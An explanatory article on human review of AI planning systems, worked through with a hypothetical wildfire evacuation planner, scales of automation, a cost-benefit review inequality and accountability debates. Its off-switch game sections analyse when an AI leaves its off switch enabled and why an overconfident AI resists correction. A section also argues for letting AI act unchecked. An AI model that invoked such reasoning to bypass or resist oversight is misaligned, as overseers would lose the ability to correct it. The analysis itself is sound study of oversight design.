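# AI Decision Support and Unchecked Autonomous Decision-Making in High-Stakes Planning

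## What it means for an AI to advise on a plan or to carry it out

AI decision support uses artificial intelligence to inform, rank or propose courses of action for a person, who then decides. In autonomous decision-making, the software carries out its own choice without a person approving it first. The difference matters most in high-stakes planning, where a bad plan can cost lives or destroy something expensive. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), lists energy grids, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare among the fields that already use planning software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning has since shifted them from rules that people write to patterns that software extracts from data.

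### A plan for a town near a wildfire

A hypothetical town has two ways out, a highway to the south and a canyon road to the north. A fire is burning a few kilometres to the east. The county's emergency manager has an AI planner that reads fire, weather and traffic data. At 5 p.m. it proposes ordering the eastern half of the town to leave immediately by the highway and sending buses to the nursing home. The western half would wait ninety minutes so that the two waves don't meet. If the fire threatens the highway before then, the western half would leave through the canyon instead.

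That is a plan, a sequence of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal, here with a branch for something that may happen. In *RADAR* (2020), Grover, Sengupta and colleagues built a planning aid for a fire chief. They write a planning problem as ⟨*M*, *I*, *G*⟩, where *M* is a model of the available actions, *I* is the current state of the world and *G* is the goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, calling an ambulance to a site requires a free ambulance at the hospital and a road between the hospital and the site, and its effect is an ambulance at the site. They divide the plan into a part already under way, a part that has been proposed and a part that is still undecided. By 5:30 the order to the eastern half has been sent, so it belongs to the first part and replanning cannot unsend it.

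Planning under uncertainty means choosing such a sequence without knowing exactly what state the world is in or what each action will do. The planner therefore has to compare plans across the many ways the evening could go. The town's manager doesn't know where the fire will spread or how much traffic the roads will be able to carry. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) cites estimates that road capacity fell by about 5% during California's 2019 Kincade Fire and by 14.2% on Interstate 5 during the 2020 Silverado Fire.

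Then there is the number of people who will actually leave. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, estimated it for the Palisades and Eaton fires, which struck Los Angeles in January 2025, by comparing counts of Facebook users before and during the fires. In the evacuation zones the share who had left peaked at about 60% for Palisades and 40% for Eaton. Across single map squares of 2.4 km a side it ran from 0% to 95%. (Meta blurs these counts for privacy, so the figure for any one square is rough.)

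Suppose the town has 4,500 cars and the highway carries 1,500 an hour. In theory, everyone can leave in three hours, or three and a half with the Silverado loss of capacity. If only 40% of the cars go, the highway clears in 72 minutes, but most of the town is still at home.

Evacuation models often leave out much of what an evacuation manager would worry about. The literature review in *A Relaxation-Based Decomposition Approach for Solving a Supported-Evacuation Problem in Wildfires* (2026) describes one earlier model as comprehensive but notes that it ignores uncertainty about the number of evacuees, travel times, open routes and service capacity.

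The planner provides decision support if the manager reads its 5 p.m. proposal and decides before any alerts go out. The same software with the same plan acts autonomously if it sends the alerts without anyone's approval.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than a prediction

A simpler job for the AI would be to predict, for each square on a map, whether it will burn tomorrow. Dayan (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping*, tested three models on this task. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because only about 5% of the squares burn, so a model that never predicts fire is about 95% accurate. At the usual cut-off, where a model flags squares it gives at least a 50% chance of burning, the three models caught between 7% and 72% of the burning squares. Dayan then lowered the cut-off until each model caught about 95%. To reach that level, the two better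 models had to flag about 15% of the map, and the weakest had to flag 63%.

A forecast of where a fire will spread can be checked against the actual fire the next day, square by square on the map, and a mistake in one square doesn't affect the others. A plan is different because its parts can't be checked separately the next day, and a mistake in one can affect the others.

The steps of a plan depend on one another. If the eastern wave leaves late, it meets the western wave on the highway, and the buses for the nursing home get stuck in the same jam. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that errors compound when software works through many steps without a person intervening. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, so the odds can be better or worse than that. A manager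 who spots the jam can reroute the second wave, but a single closed road can ruin four steps at once.

Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they reach. Rafi and Hasan trained a traffic model on ordinary Los Angeles traffic from late 2024 and tested it on the first day and a half of the January fires. It did very well, but its typical error was 292 vehicles an hour for forecasts one hour ahead and 435 across horizons of one to six hours. The model also takes no evacuation orders as input, so the manager can use it to forecast traffic but not to learn how traffic would differ if the western half left first. A planner needs that comparison.

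The outcomes of a decision become known late, and some are never known. The Eaton Fire started at 6:18 p.m. on January 7. Jiang and colleagues report that the east side of Altadena was ordered to evacuate at about 8 p.m. and the west side at 3:25 the next morning. Departures from the west side peaked only after 8 a.m. Of the 17 deaths they count in that fire, 15 were in the area first ordered to evacuate at 3:25. At midnight, nobody could yet have judged by its results the choice not to order the west side to evacuate. Nobody will ever observe how many people would have left if the order had come earlier, though it would probably have been more, since late and night-time orders were associated with lower departure rates in both fires they studied.

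The goal can be wrong. Suppose someone tells the planner to minimise the time until the highway is clear. As the 72 minutes above show, the highway clears fastest when most people stay home. A planner that strongly optimises for this goal may therefore favour small evacuation zones and late orders, and every step of its plan will be correct by its own measure. Widening the zones can also put people at risk. Dayan points out that overly broad zones set off "shadow evacuations", in which people outside the official area leave as well and can trap those in real danger behind them.

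### Scales of automation

Between a manager who plans alone and a planner that runs the evacuation by itself lie many intermediate arrangements. The best-known way of ordering them comes from a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the form that later writers mostly use, and with the evacuation planner put in, the ten levels run as follows:

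1. The manager makes the plan without help.
2. The planner lists every option it finds.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that one if the manager approves.
6. It gives the manager a limited time to veto, say five minutes, and then sends the order.
7. It sends the order and then tells the manager.
8. It sends the order and tells the manager only on request.
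9. It sends the order and tells the manager only if its own rules call for that.
10. It sends the order and leaves the manager out altogether.

Levels 2 to 5 are decision support. Autonomous action begins at level 6, where silence counts as consent. (If the manager is asleep, level 6 and level 7 are the same level.)

Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. One problem with the ladder is that it gives a single number to a system that does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) therefore separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. The town's planner might collect sensor data and forecast the fire without human help, recommend one plan out of several,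 and have no connection to the alert system. Grover and colleagues designed their fire chief's aid in roughly this way, with information-gathering at level 7, less automation in the later stages, and no acting stage.

They also rejected level 10 for gathering information, because a system at that level could acquire facts without displaying them. If the planning software removes the canyon road from the map because one sensor reports smoke, and doesn't tell the manager, the manager still chooses the route, but only from the options the software has left. Wood and colleagues raise a related worry that decision support can undermine judgement through the way options are framed and people's tendency to rely on automated advice.

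Feng and colleagues start from the person's side and ask what role the user plays. Their five levels, with the emergency manager as user, look like this:

| User's role | What happens in the evacuation |
|---|---|
| Operator | The manager draws the zones and asks the planner for road counts or suggestions |
| Collaborator | Both edit the plan; the planner schedules buses while the manager handles the zones, and the manager can take over any task |
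| Consultant | The planner leads, asks for local knowledge and preferences, and revises the plan on request |
| Approver | The planner runs the evacuation and turns to the manager only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off |
| Observer | The manager can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable planner can be required to ask before every step, and a simple one can run alone on a narrow task. They also acknowledge two weaknesses in the approver role: users who lose interest may rubber-stamp whatever comes up, and the software may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about. They add that users who step in when the information is too complex for them to follow can introduce errors that the software would have avoided.

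### In the loop, on the loop, and unchecked

Lawyers and soldiers mostly use just three terms. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its decisions or watching to intervene. DiNapoli (2026) uses the terms in much this way in *The End of the Loop* and cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on weapons, which reserved "in the loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses AI to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage.

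How much a human on the loop can do depends on how much time there is to intervene. An alert reaches phones in seconds, and a manager who notices a mistake a minute later can send a correction but can't call back cars that have already left. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes the general point that these systems will often act too fast for a suitable intervention.

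None of these terms settles whether anything would catch a bad plan. An action is unchecked if no effective test, by a person, another system or a fixed rule, stands between the choice and its effect. That is a separate question from whether a person is present, and all four combinations occur:

| | An effective test | No effective test |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves** | The manager compares each order with live road closures and sends back the bad ones | The manager taps "approve" at 3 a.m. on the fortieth request of the night |
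| **No person approves** | A program blocks any order that routes cars onto a closed road | The planner's alerts go straight to phones |

The top right cell causes confusion because it nominally has a human in the loop. Dayan's fire maps show how a designer can build such a system without meaning to. One version of the method sorts the map into SAFE, MONITOR and EVACUATE, and sends the uncertain MONITOR squares to a person. In testing, no squares were marked SAFE and between 4% and 15% of the map was marked EVACUATE, so a person had to review at least 85% of it. A reviewer with that workload and a fire approaching will test very little.

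Legal scholars have reached a similar view. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want policymakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, and to stop adding people to such systems carelessly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these systems can fail for reasons outside the person's control, and the law then risks scapegoating that person.

The bottom left cell also has limits. A program that blocks closed roads has no information about the nursing home, and if it uses the same out-of-date road map as the planner, it will miss the errors that the map causes. The quality of a check, whether by a person or a program, depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of harmful plans it stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of good plans it stops. A check that stops every plan has a perfect detection rate, but it also stops every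 good plan, so nobody is evacuated before the fire reaches the town.

### Stakes, reversibility and verifiability

How much checking a plan needs varies with the task. A review is worth the delay when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm the delay is likely to cause. That judgement depends largely on three properties of the plan.

*Stakes* are the size of the loss if the plan is wrong. If the town evacuates unnecessarily, residents lose a night's sleep and some money, and someone might crash on the highway, but people can die if it fails to evacuate when it needs to.

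*Reversibility* is how completely, how quickly and with how much effort or loss someone can undo an action. It differs between steps of the same plan. The manager can bring the western order forward at any time before 6:30, but turning a column of cars around in a canyon may take so long that the fire reaches them first.

*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably one can tell whether a plan is good, before or after carrying it out. A program can easily check that every bus in the evacuation plan exists and every road connects. But that tests the plan against the planner's model of the town, and the fire may not follow the model. Some questions are hard to answer even within the model. Sarwar studies problems that mix discrete steps with quantities that change continuously, as an evacuation does with its orders and its spreading fire. Planning for these problems is undecidable in general,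 meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. So if the planner finds no way to evacuate the western half, the manager may be unable to tell whether no such plan exists or the software failed to find it.

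## When a human check on a plan is worth its cost

Reviewing a plan always takes time, but it helps only when the reviewer stops a bad one. Whether the town's emergency manager should approve each of the planner's orders therefore depends partly on how many bad orders the manager would stop and how much time the reviews would take.

### The review inequality

Suppose a plan is harmful with probability *p*. A harmful plan costs *L* if it goes ahead, and a good plan gains *G*. Zero is whatever happens without the plan. In the town, say, the manager falls back on an evacuation scheme that the county already has on paper. If the planner acts unchecked, the average result per plan is:

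(1 − *p*)·*G* − *p*·*L*

Now a reviewer looks at every plan and stops a share *d* of the harmful ones (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the good ones (the false rejection rate). Each review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The average result becomes:

(1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*G* − *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* − *c*

Subtracting one from the other leaves a short condition. Review beats unchecked action when:

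*p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*G* + *c*

A human check on a plan is worthwhile when the harm the reviewer prevents is greater than the value lost by wrongly stopping good plans, plus the time and resources spent on the review.

For the evacuation, suppose *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05, *G* = 10 and *c* = 1. Out of 1,000 plans, 20 are harmful and the reviewer stops 10 of them. If each harmful plan causes a loss of *L* = 1,000, that saves 10,000. The reviewer also stops 49 of the 980 good plans, which loses 490, and the reviews cost 1,000. The net gain is 8,510, or 8.51 per plan. If *L* is only 100, stopping the same 10 harmful plans saves 1,000, and review has a net loss of 0.49 per plan. Review breaks even at *L* = 149.

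This reviewer misses half of the harmful plans. At *L* = 1,000, even one who caught 8% would do better than no reviewer, while at *L* = 100 the reviewer would have to catch about 75%. (How much real reviewers catch is a question for experiments, which come later.)

There is a trap in the inequality, though. It compares review with unchecked action and leaves out the option of not using the planner at all:

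| Average result per plan | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The planner acts unchecked | +7.80 | −10.20 |
| A reviewer checks each plan | +7.31 | −1.69 |
| The town keeps its paper scheme | 0 | 0 |

At the higher stakes, review greatly improves the planner, but the town still shouldn't use it. The reviewer would have to catch more than about 58% of the harmful plans for the planner and reviewer together to do better than the paper scheme.

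A forerunner of this approach is the expected-value test in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which determines whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

The value of *c* varies from case to case. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) discusses experts who make a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation. The advice can improve a judgement only by contradicting it, and experts spend a lot of time on contradictions, so *c* is highest in the cases where a second opinion could help. The paper gives double reading, in which two radiologists read the same scan, as an example of a check that proved too expensive. It improves accuracy but doubles the cost of diagnosis, and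 US hospitals have not widely adopted it. Wolczynski and colleagues propose an AI adviser that gives advice only when the expected improvement justifies the expert's time. A plan reviewer could likewise look only at plans for which the inequality holds, but that requires a trustworthy *p* for each plan.

### Why the risk may be higher than the AI reports

The planner's own estimate is the obvious source for *p*, but it leaves out the chance that the planner's model of the world is wrong. Suppose the planner reports a 2% risk, which is correct if its road map is up to date. There is a 5% chance that the map is out of date, in which case 30% of its plans are harmful. The real risk is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. At *L* = 100, using 3.4% instead of 2% changes the value of review from a loss of 0.49 per plan to a gain of 0.22.

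The planner's objective may also leave out something people value. If the goal is to clear the highway quickly, for example, the reported risk is only the risk of clearing it slowly, so a plan that leaves most of the town at home could count as a success.

Unfamiliar conditions are a further problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists model drift, where performance degrades over time, and failures in unexpected situations among the ways AI systems cause harm. The traffic model in the previous section learned from ordinary days in Los Angeles, and few planners will have much data on a fast-moving fire at the edge of a town.

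Even if errors like these make a plan look worse than it is as often as they make it look better, a planner that compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high.

### The off-switch game

A well-designed planner whose estimates might be wrong should arguably account for that and ask for review without being forced to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this happens. Their game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth zero, and the action is worth *U* to the person, who knows its value. The robot aims to maximise the person's payoff but has only a probability distribution over *U*.

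Here the evacuation planner takes the robot's place. It assigns an 80% chance that an order is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Sending the order at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the planner first asks a manager who always decides correctly, the order goes out only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the manager prevents.

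If the person is perfectly rational, asking is provably never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99% confident gains a little by asking.

That changes once the person makes mistakes. If the manager gets a share *e* of both good and bad orders wrong, asking is worth 8 − 14*e*, which beats acting at once only while *e* is below about 43%. If the planner is instead 99% sure of the +10, acting at once is worth 9.6, and asking beats that only if the manager errs less than 3% of the time. (This is the review inequality with *c* set to zero, seen from the planner's side.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing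 it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The value of a check also depends on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes. The person in their model errs mostly on close calls, approving an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the manager wrongly rejects the +10 order 27% of the time but approves the −30 order only 5% of the time, and asking is still worth 5.6. The model seems generous to a tired reviewer, who may miss large errors as readily as small ones.

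When the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the robot's next best option has an exact form:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|·Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's approvals track the action's real value. The second is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the robot at random.

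An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve this by making the planner very unsure of itself, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this much uncertainty reduces performance, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the game with machine-learning models that infer a person's preferences from past choices. In their version, the person has a limited ability to tell options apart and may choose at random between those of similar value. They again found that the AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person prefers.

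All of this assumes that the AI's goal is the person's own good, so it offers no reassurance about software that pursues something else. It also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the second assumption. In their main example an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth zero:

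| Payoff from running the code | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Refusing on 1.0 avoids the crash, with its loss of 5, but also gives up the gain of 3. If the AI runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average rises to 7/4. So the best policy skips review some of the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and answering carries no penalty.

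Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always ask without losing anything if the person has all the relevant information it has, and that it never needs to ask if it has all the relevant information the person has. Between these extremes, giving the person somewhat more information can mean that the AI asks less often under the best policy. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision.

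So in the town, a manager who has just phoned the nursing home adds information that a manager looking at the planner's own screen does not.

### New information, misused advice and shared errors

The same idea applies when the AI advises and the person decides. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of AI advice into two parts:

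benefit of advice = value of the new information − behavioural penalty

The value of the new information in the advice is how much it would improve the decisions of someone who used it perfectly. The penalty is what the person loses by using it imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the advice.

They concentrate on one imperfection, *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose the manager is estimating when the fire will reach the highway. General experience is worth ten clues, and the manager has ten more from tonight's reports. The AI's forecast rests on five clues, all equally reliable, and the manager treats all five as new. Their formulas then give the following results, where error means the average squared error in arbitrary units:

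| Clues in the forecast that the manager already had | Error without AI | Error with AI | Value of new information | Behavioural penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.500 | 0.432 | 0.070 | 0.002 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0.035 |

The forecast is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it makes the manager's judgment worse, because the manager counts four clues twice and gains only one new clue.

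In this model, advice always helps if the person already has fewer than half of the AI's clues. Above half, advice from a weak AI does harm, and only a stronger AI helps. With the numbers used here, once the overlap passes 75%, the manager alone or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate, always does better than the assisted manager. Amin and colleagues also find that if AI keeps improving while people keep misusing it in the same way, the AI alone eventually does best at any overlap above zero. This would never happen if people used the advice perfectly, so training them or redesigning the interface can postpone it.

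The model covers only one estimate and one bias, and a manager's decision to veto an evacuation order is more complicated. Still, the model explains why agreement can mislead. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both rely on the same faulty scan and always make the same errors, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

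Shared errors weaken plan review in the same way. The *d* in the review inequality is the share of *this planner's* harmful plans that the reviewer stops, which may be much lower than the reviewer's general ability suggests. Suppose 60% of the planner's harmful plans come from an out-of-date road map that the manager also uses. The manager catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so *d* is 0.32. At *L* = 1,000, with the other numbers as before, review gains 4.91 per plan, compared with 14.51 if the manager caught 80% of all harmful plans. Phoning someone on the canyon road might catch some of the map errors, but adding a second manager with the same map wouldn't.

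### The case for letting the AI act

A plan sometimes turns out better without a human check, because when people are less accurate than the software, their corrections make results worse on average. Green (2021), a critic of government algorithms, accepts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that there is evidence they predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under community pressure. The city went back to human judgement, which found far fewer of the defective pipes.

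Human reviewers are also inconsistent, and one may approve a plan at noon that another would reject at 3 a.m. This inconsistency raises *f* without necessarily raising *d*. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases.

Review also causes delay. At *L* = 1,000, review stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 9.51, so if each five minutes of waiting adds 1 to *c*, the manager has about 48 minutes to answer. The harm from waiting is unlikely to grow so steadily, and it may jump when the fire reaches the highway. If the manager is asleep or handling another emergency, a good order can arrive too late to save anyone. Most of the Eaton Fire deaths were in the area that received its first order at 3:25 a.m. That doesn't show that software would have sent the order sooner, but it does show why *c* should include delay.

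In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that where machines decide better than people, calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way to calls for a right to a machine decision.

A planner can act without human review and still be checked. Suppose an automated check stops only 30% of harmful plans, wrongly stops 1% of good ones and costs 0.01 to run. At *L* = 100 it gains 0.49 per plan, while the human reviewer loses 0.49. The case for autonomy is strongest where such a check exists and delay causes large losses. It is much weaker where the main evidence for the planner's accuracy is its own confidence.

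In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that machines should make decisions because people make them badly. They say this argument leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. If they are right, a person may have a role even when they are less accurate than the machine.

### Accountability, legitimacy and the right to object

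When someone dies because of an evacuation order, the public can question the manager who approved it and a court can punish them, but neither can do much to an AI planner. Requiring a person's approval therefore seems to keep someone accountable, which gives that person a reason to be careful.

The person held responsible for a decision may not be the one who had control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from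 another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that attention shifted to them and away from the people who had designed the control room, cut corners on valve tests and put up with weeks of clogged pipes. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

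Accountability is a good reason to require human approval only if the approver has the information, time and authority to reject the plan. A manager who has thirty seconds to decide and no independent information about the roads is there mainly to take the blame. Even a capable approver shouldn't be the only person accountable, because someone else chose the planning system and set its objective.

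Legitimacy is a separate argument for a human check. A government that orders people out of their homes arguably owes them a decision by someone with authority, who has considered their circumstances and can give reasons. Huq tests four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the quality of the reasoning itself, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them is enough. Human officials often give no reasons either, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. A human decision is also not always more dignified, because a hurried official who passes judgement on a stranger's flaws can be more humiliating than an impersonal program.

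Huq accepts that machines shouldn't decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision requires ethical judgement. Whether to delay 300 residents to get 40 nursing-home patients out first is that kind of decision. That doesn't mean a person must approve every order during the fire. Huq suggests that disputes about human decisions are really about *when* people are involved, since they are always involved at some point. The county could decide the nursing home's priority in public, months earlier, and write it into the planner's rules. That seems to address the concern about legitimacy better than having a manager approve orders on a screen, at least for choices the county can foresee.

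Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one official took the trouble to look. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises the main objection, which is that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, and traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with built-in protections for due process, privacy and equality.

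The objection applies strongly to a reviewer who reads the same file and forms a different hunch. It applies less to an appeal like Taylor's, because applicants can correct errors in the file about themselves, and by Garber and colleagues' reasoning, a check gets its value from new information. In emergencies, however, an appeal after the fire comes too late for a family that stayed home on a bad order, so people must be able to contest orders by phone during the evacuation.

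Green's objection applies to all three arguments. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight described and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores if they are allowed only to confirm what judges would have decided anyway.

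A reviewer may overlook the same things an algorithm leaves out. Green cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised. If the algorithm leaves out how long it takes to load wheelchairs at the nursing home, the manager can allow for it, but may not think to. Green advises fixing the algorithm or no longer using it.

The review inequality treats *p* as fixed, but Green's argument implies that it isn't. Suppose the county would insist on a planner with a 2% risk of harm if nobody reviewed its plans, but accepts a cheaper planner with a 4% risk because there is a reviewer. At *L* = 1,000, the reviewed planner averages −11.88 per plan, which is worse than the safer planner's −10.20 without review. Whether officials relax their standards this much is an empirical question that a survey of policy documents can't settle.

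Green would keep human oversight but require institutions to justify both the algorithm and the oversight. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and it couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case. Under that rule, the town would have to measure *d* before it turned on the planner.

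## How stakes, reversibility and verifiability change the oversight a plan needs

The steps of an evacuation plan range from booking buses to sending 2,000 cars into a canyon. If the manager has to approve every step, they spend time on the bookings that they need for reviewing the canyon order. Stakes, reversibility and verifiability each affect a different part of the review inequality, so a county can use them to decide what oversight each step needs.

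Higher stakes add much more to the value of a good reviewer than to that of a poor one. With the earlier figures, where the reviewer stops half of the harmful plans, every extra 100 of possible loss adds 1 to the average value of a review. If the reviewer stops only a tenth of them, the same extra loss adds 0.2.

### Undoing a mistake

A review prevents less loss when a plan can be reversed. Suppose a wrong order costs 1,000 if nobody corrects it, but staff notice half of these mistakes in time to recover 80% of the loss. The average loss is then 600, and the net gain from a reviewer who stops half of the harmful plans falls from 8.51 to 4.51 per plan.

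*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI models that build, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". That holds only if someone notices the error. A wrong order sent at midnight stands until morning if nobody sees it before then, even if correcting it would take only ten seconds.

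*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback also needs a clearly defined safe state to return to. For a database, that may be last night's backup, but an evacuation in progress at 5:45 p.m. has no such state. Pressing the emergency off-switch then would leave cars on the highway and buses half loaded.

A mistake early in a plan can be worse than the same mistake later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can discard without further effect, with an early irreversible step by an agent (software that takes actions), which limits all later corrections. For example, if a planning agent has already sent every bus to the wrong side of town, any new plan has to start with the buses there.

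### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

Clearing a forest now rules out keeping it next year, while keeping it now leaves both choices open. Waiting may therefore be better if people expect to learn more about the forest's value, even when clearing it has the higher expected value today. Economists trace this irreversibility effect to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to separate work by Henry in the same year.

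The town's manager faces a similar choice if, at 5 p.m., the planner proposes sending the western half out through the canyon immediately. The order is worth +100 if the canyon stays clear (an 80% chance) and −300 if the fire enters it (a 20% chance). Keeping people at home for now is worth 0. At 6 p.m. an aircraft will report which way the fire is moving, but waiting until then lowers the benefit of a safe departure to 80.

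| Choice | Canyon stays clear (80%) | Fire enters canyon (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cars at 5 p.m. | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Never send them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send them at 6 p.m. without the report | +80 | −300 | +4 |
| Wait for the report and send them only if the canyon is clear | +80 | 0 | +64 |

A planner that compares "send now" with "never send" would send the cars, since 20 is more than 0. Waiting for the report is worth more than three times as much. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for a two-period choice like this one. Acting now is best only if:

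NPV > QOV + SOV

NPV is the gain from acting now rather than never, here 20. SOV, the *simple option value*, is the value of being able to act later even without news, here 4. QOV, the *quasi-option value*, is the value the news adds if the manager waits, here 64 − 4 = 60. Since the NPV of 20 is less than the combined option value of 64, the manager should wait.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that standard expected-value optimisation, on which most AI systems rely, systematically underweights this benefit because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation. This criticism is fair for a planner that compares only the first two rows of the table. But the last row is also an ordinary expected value, so a planner that includes "wait for the report, then decide" as an option and estimates its value properly will get the right answer.

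Waiting for the aircraft's report is better than sending the cars at 5 p.m. only if the report's accuracy is above about 65%. More generally, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming, which may also be permanent. In the town example, suppose the hour's delay carries a 5% chance that the fire reaches homes before anyone leaves, causing an extra loss of 1,000. Waiting is then worth only 14, and the manager should send the cars immediately.

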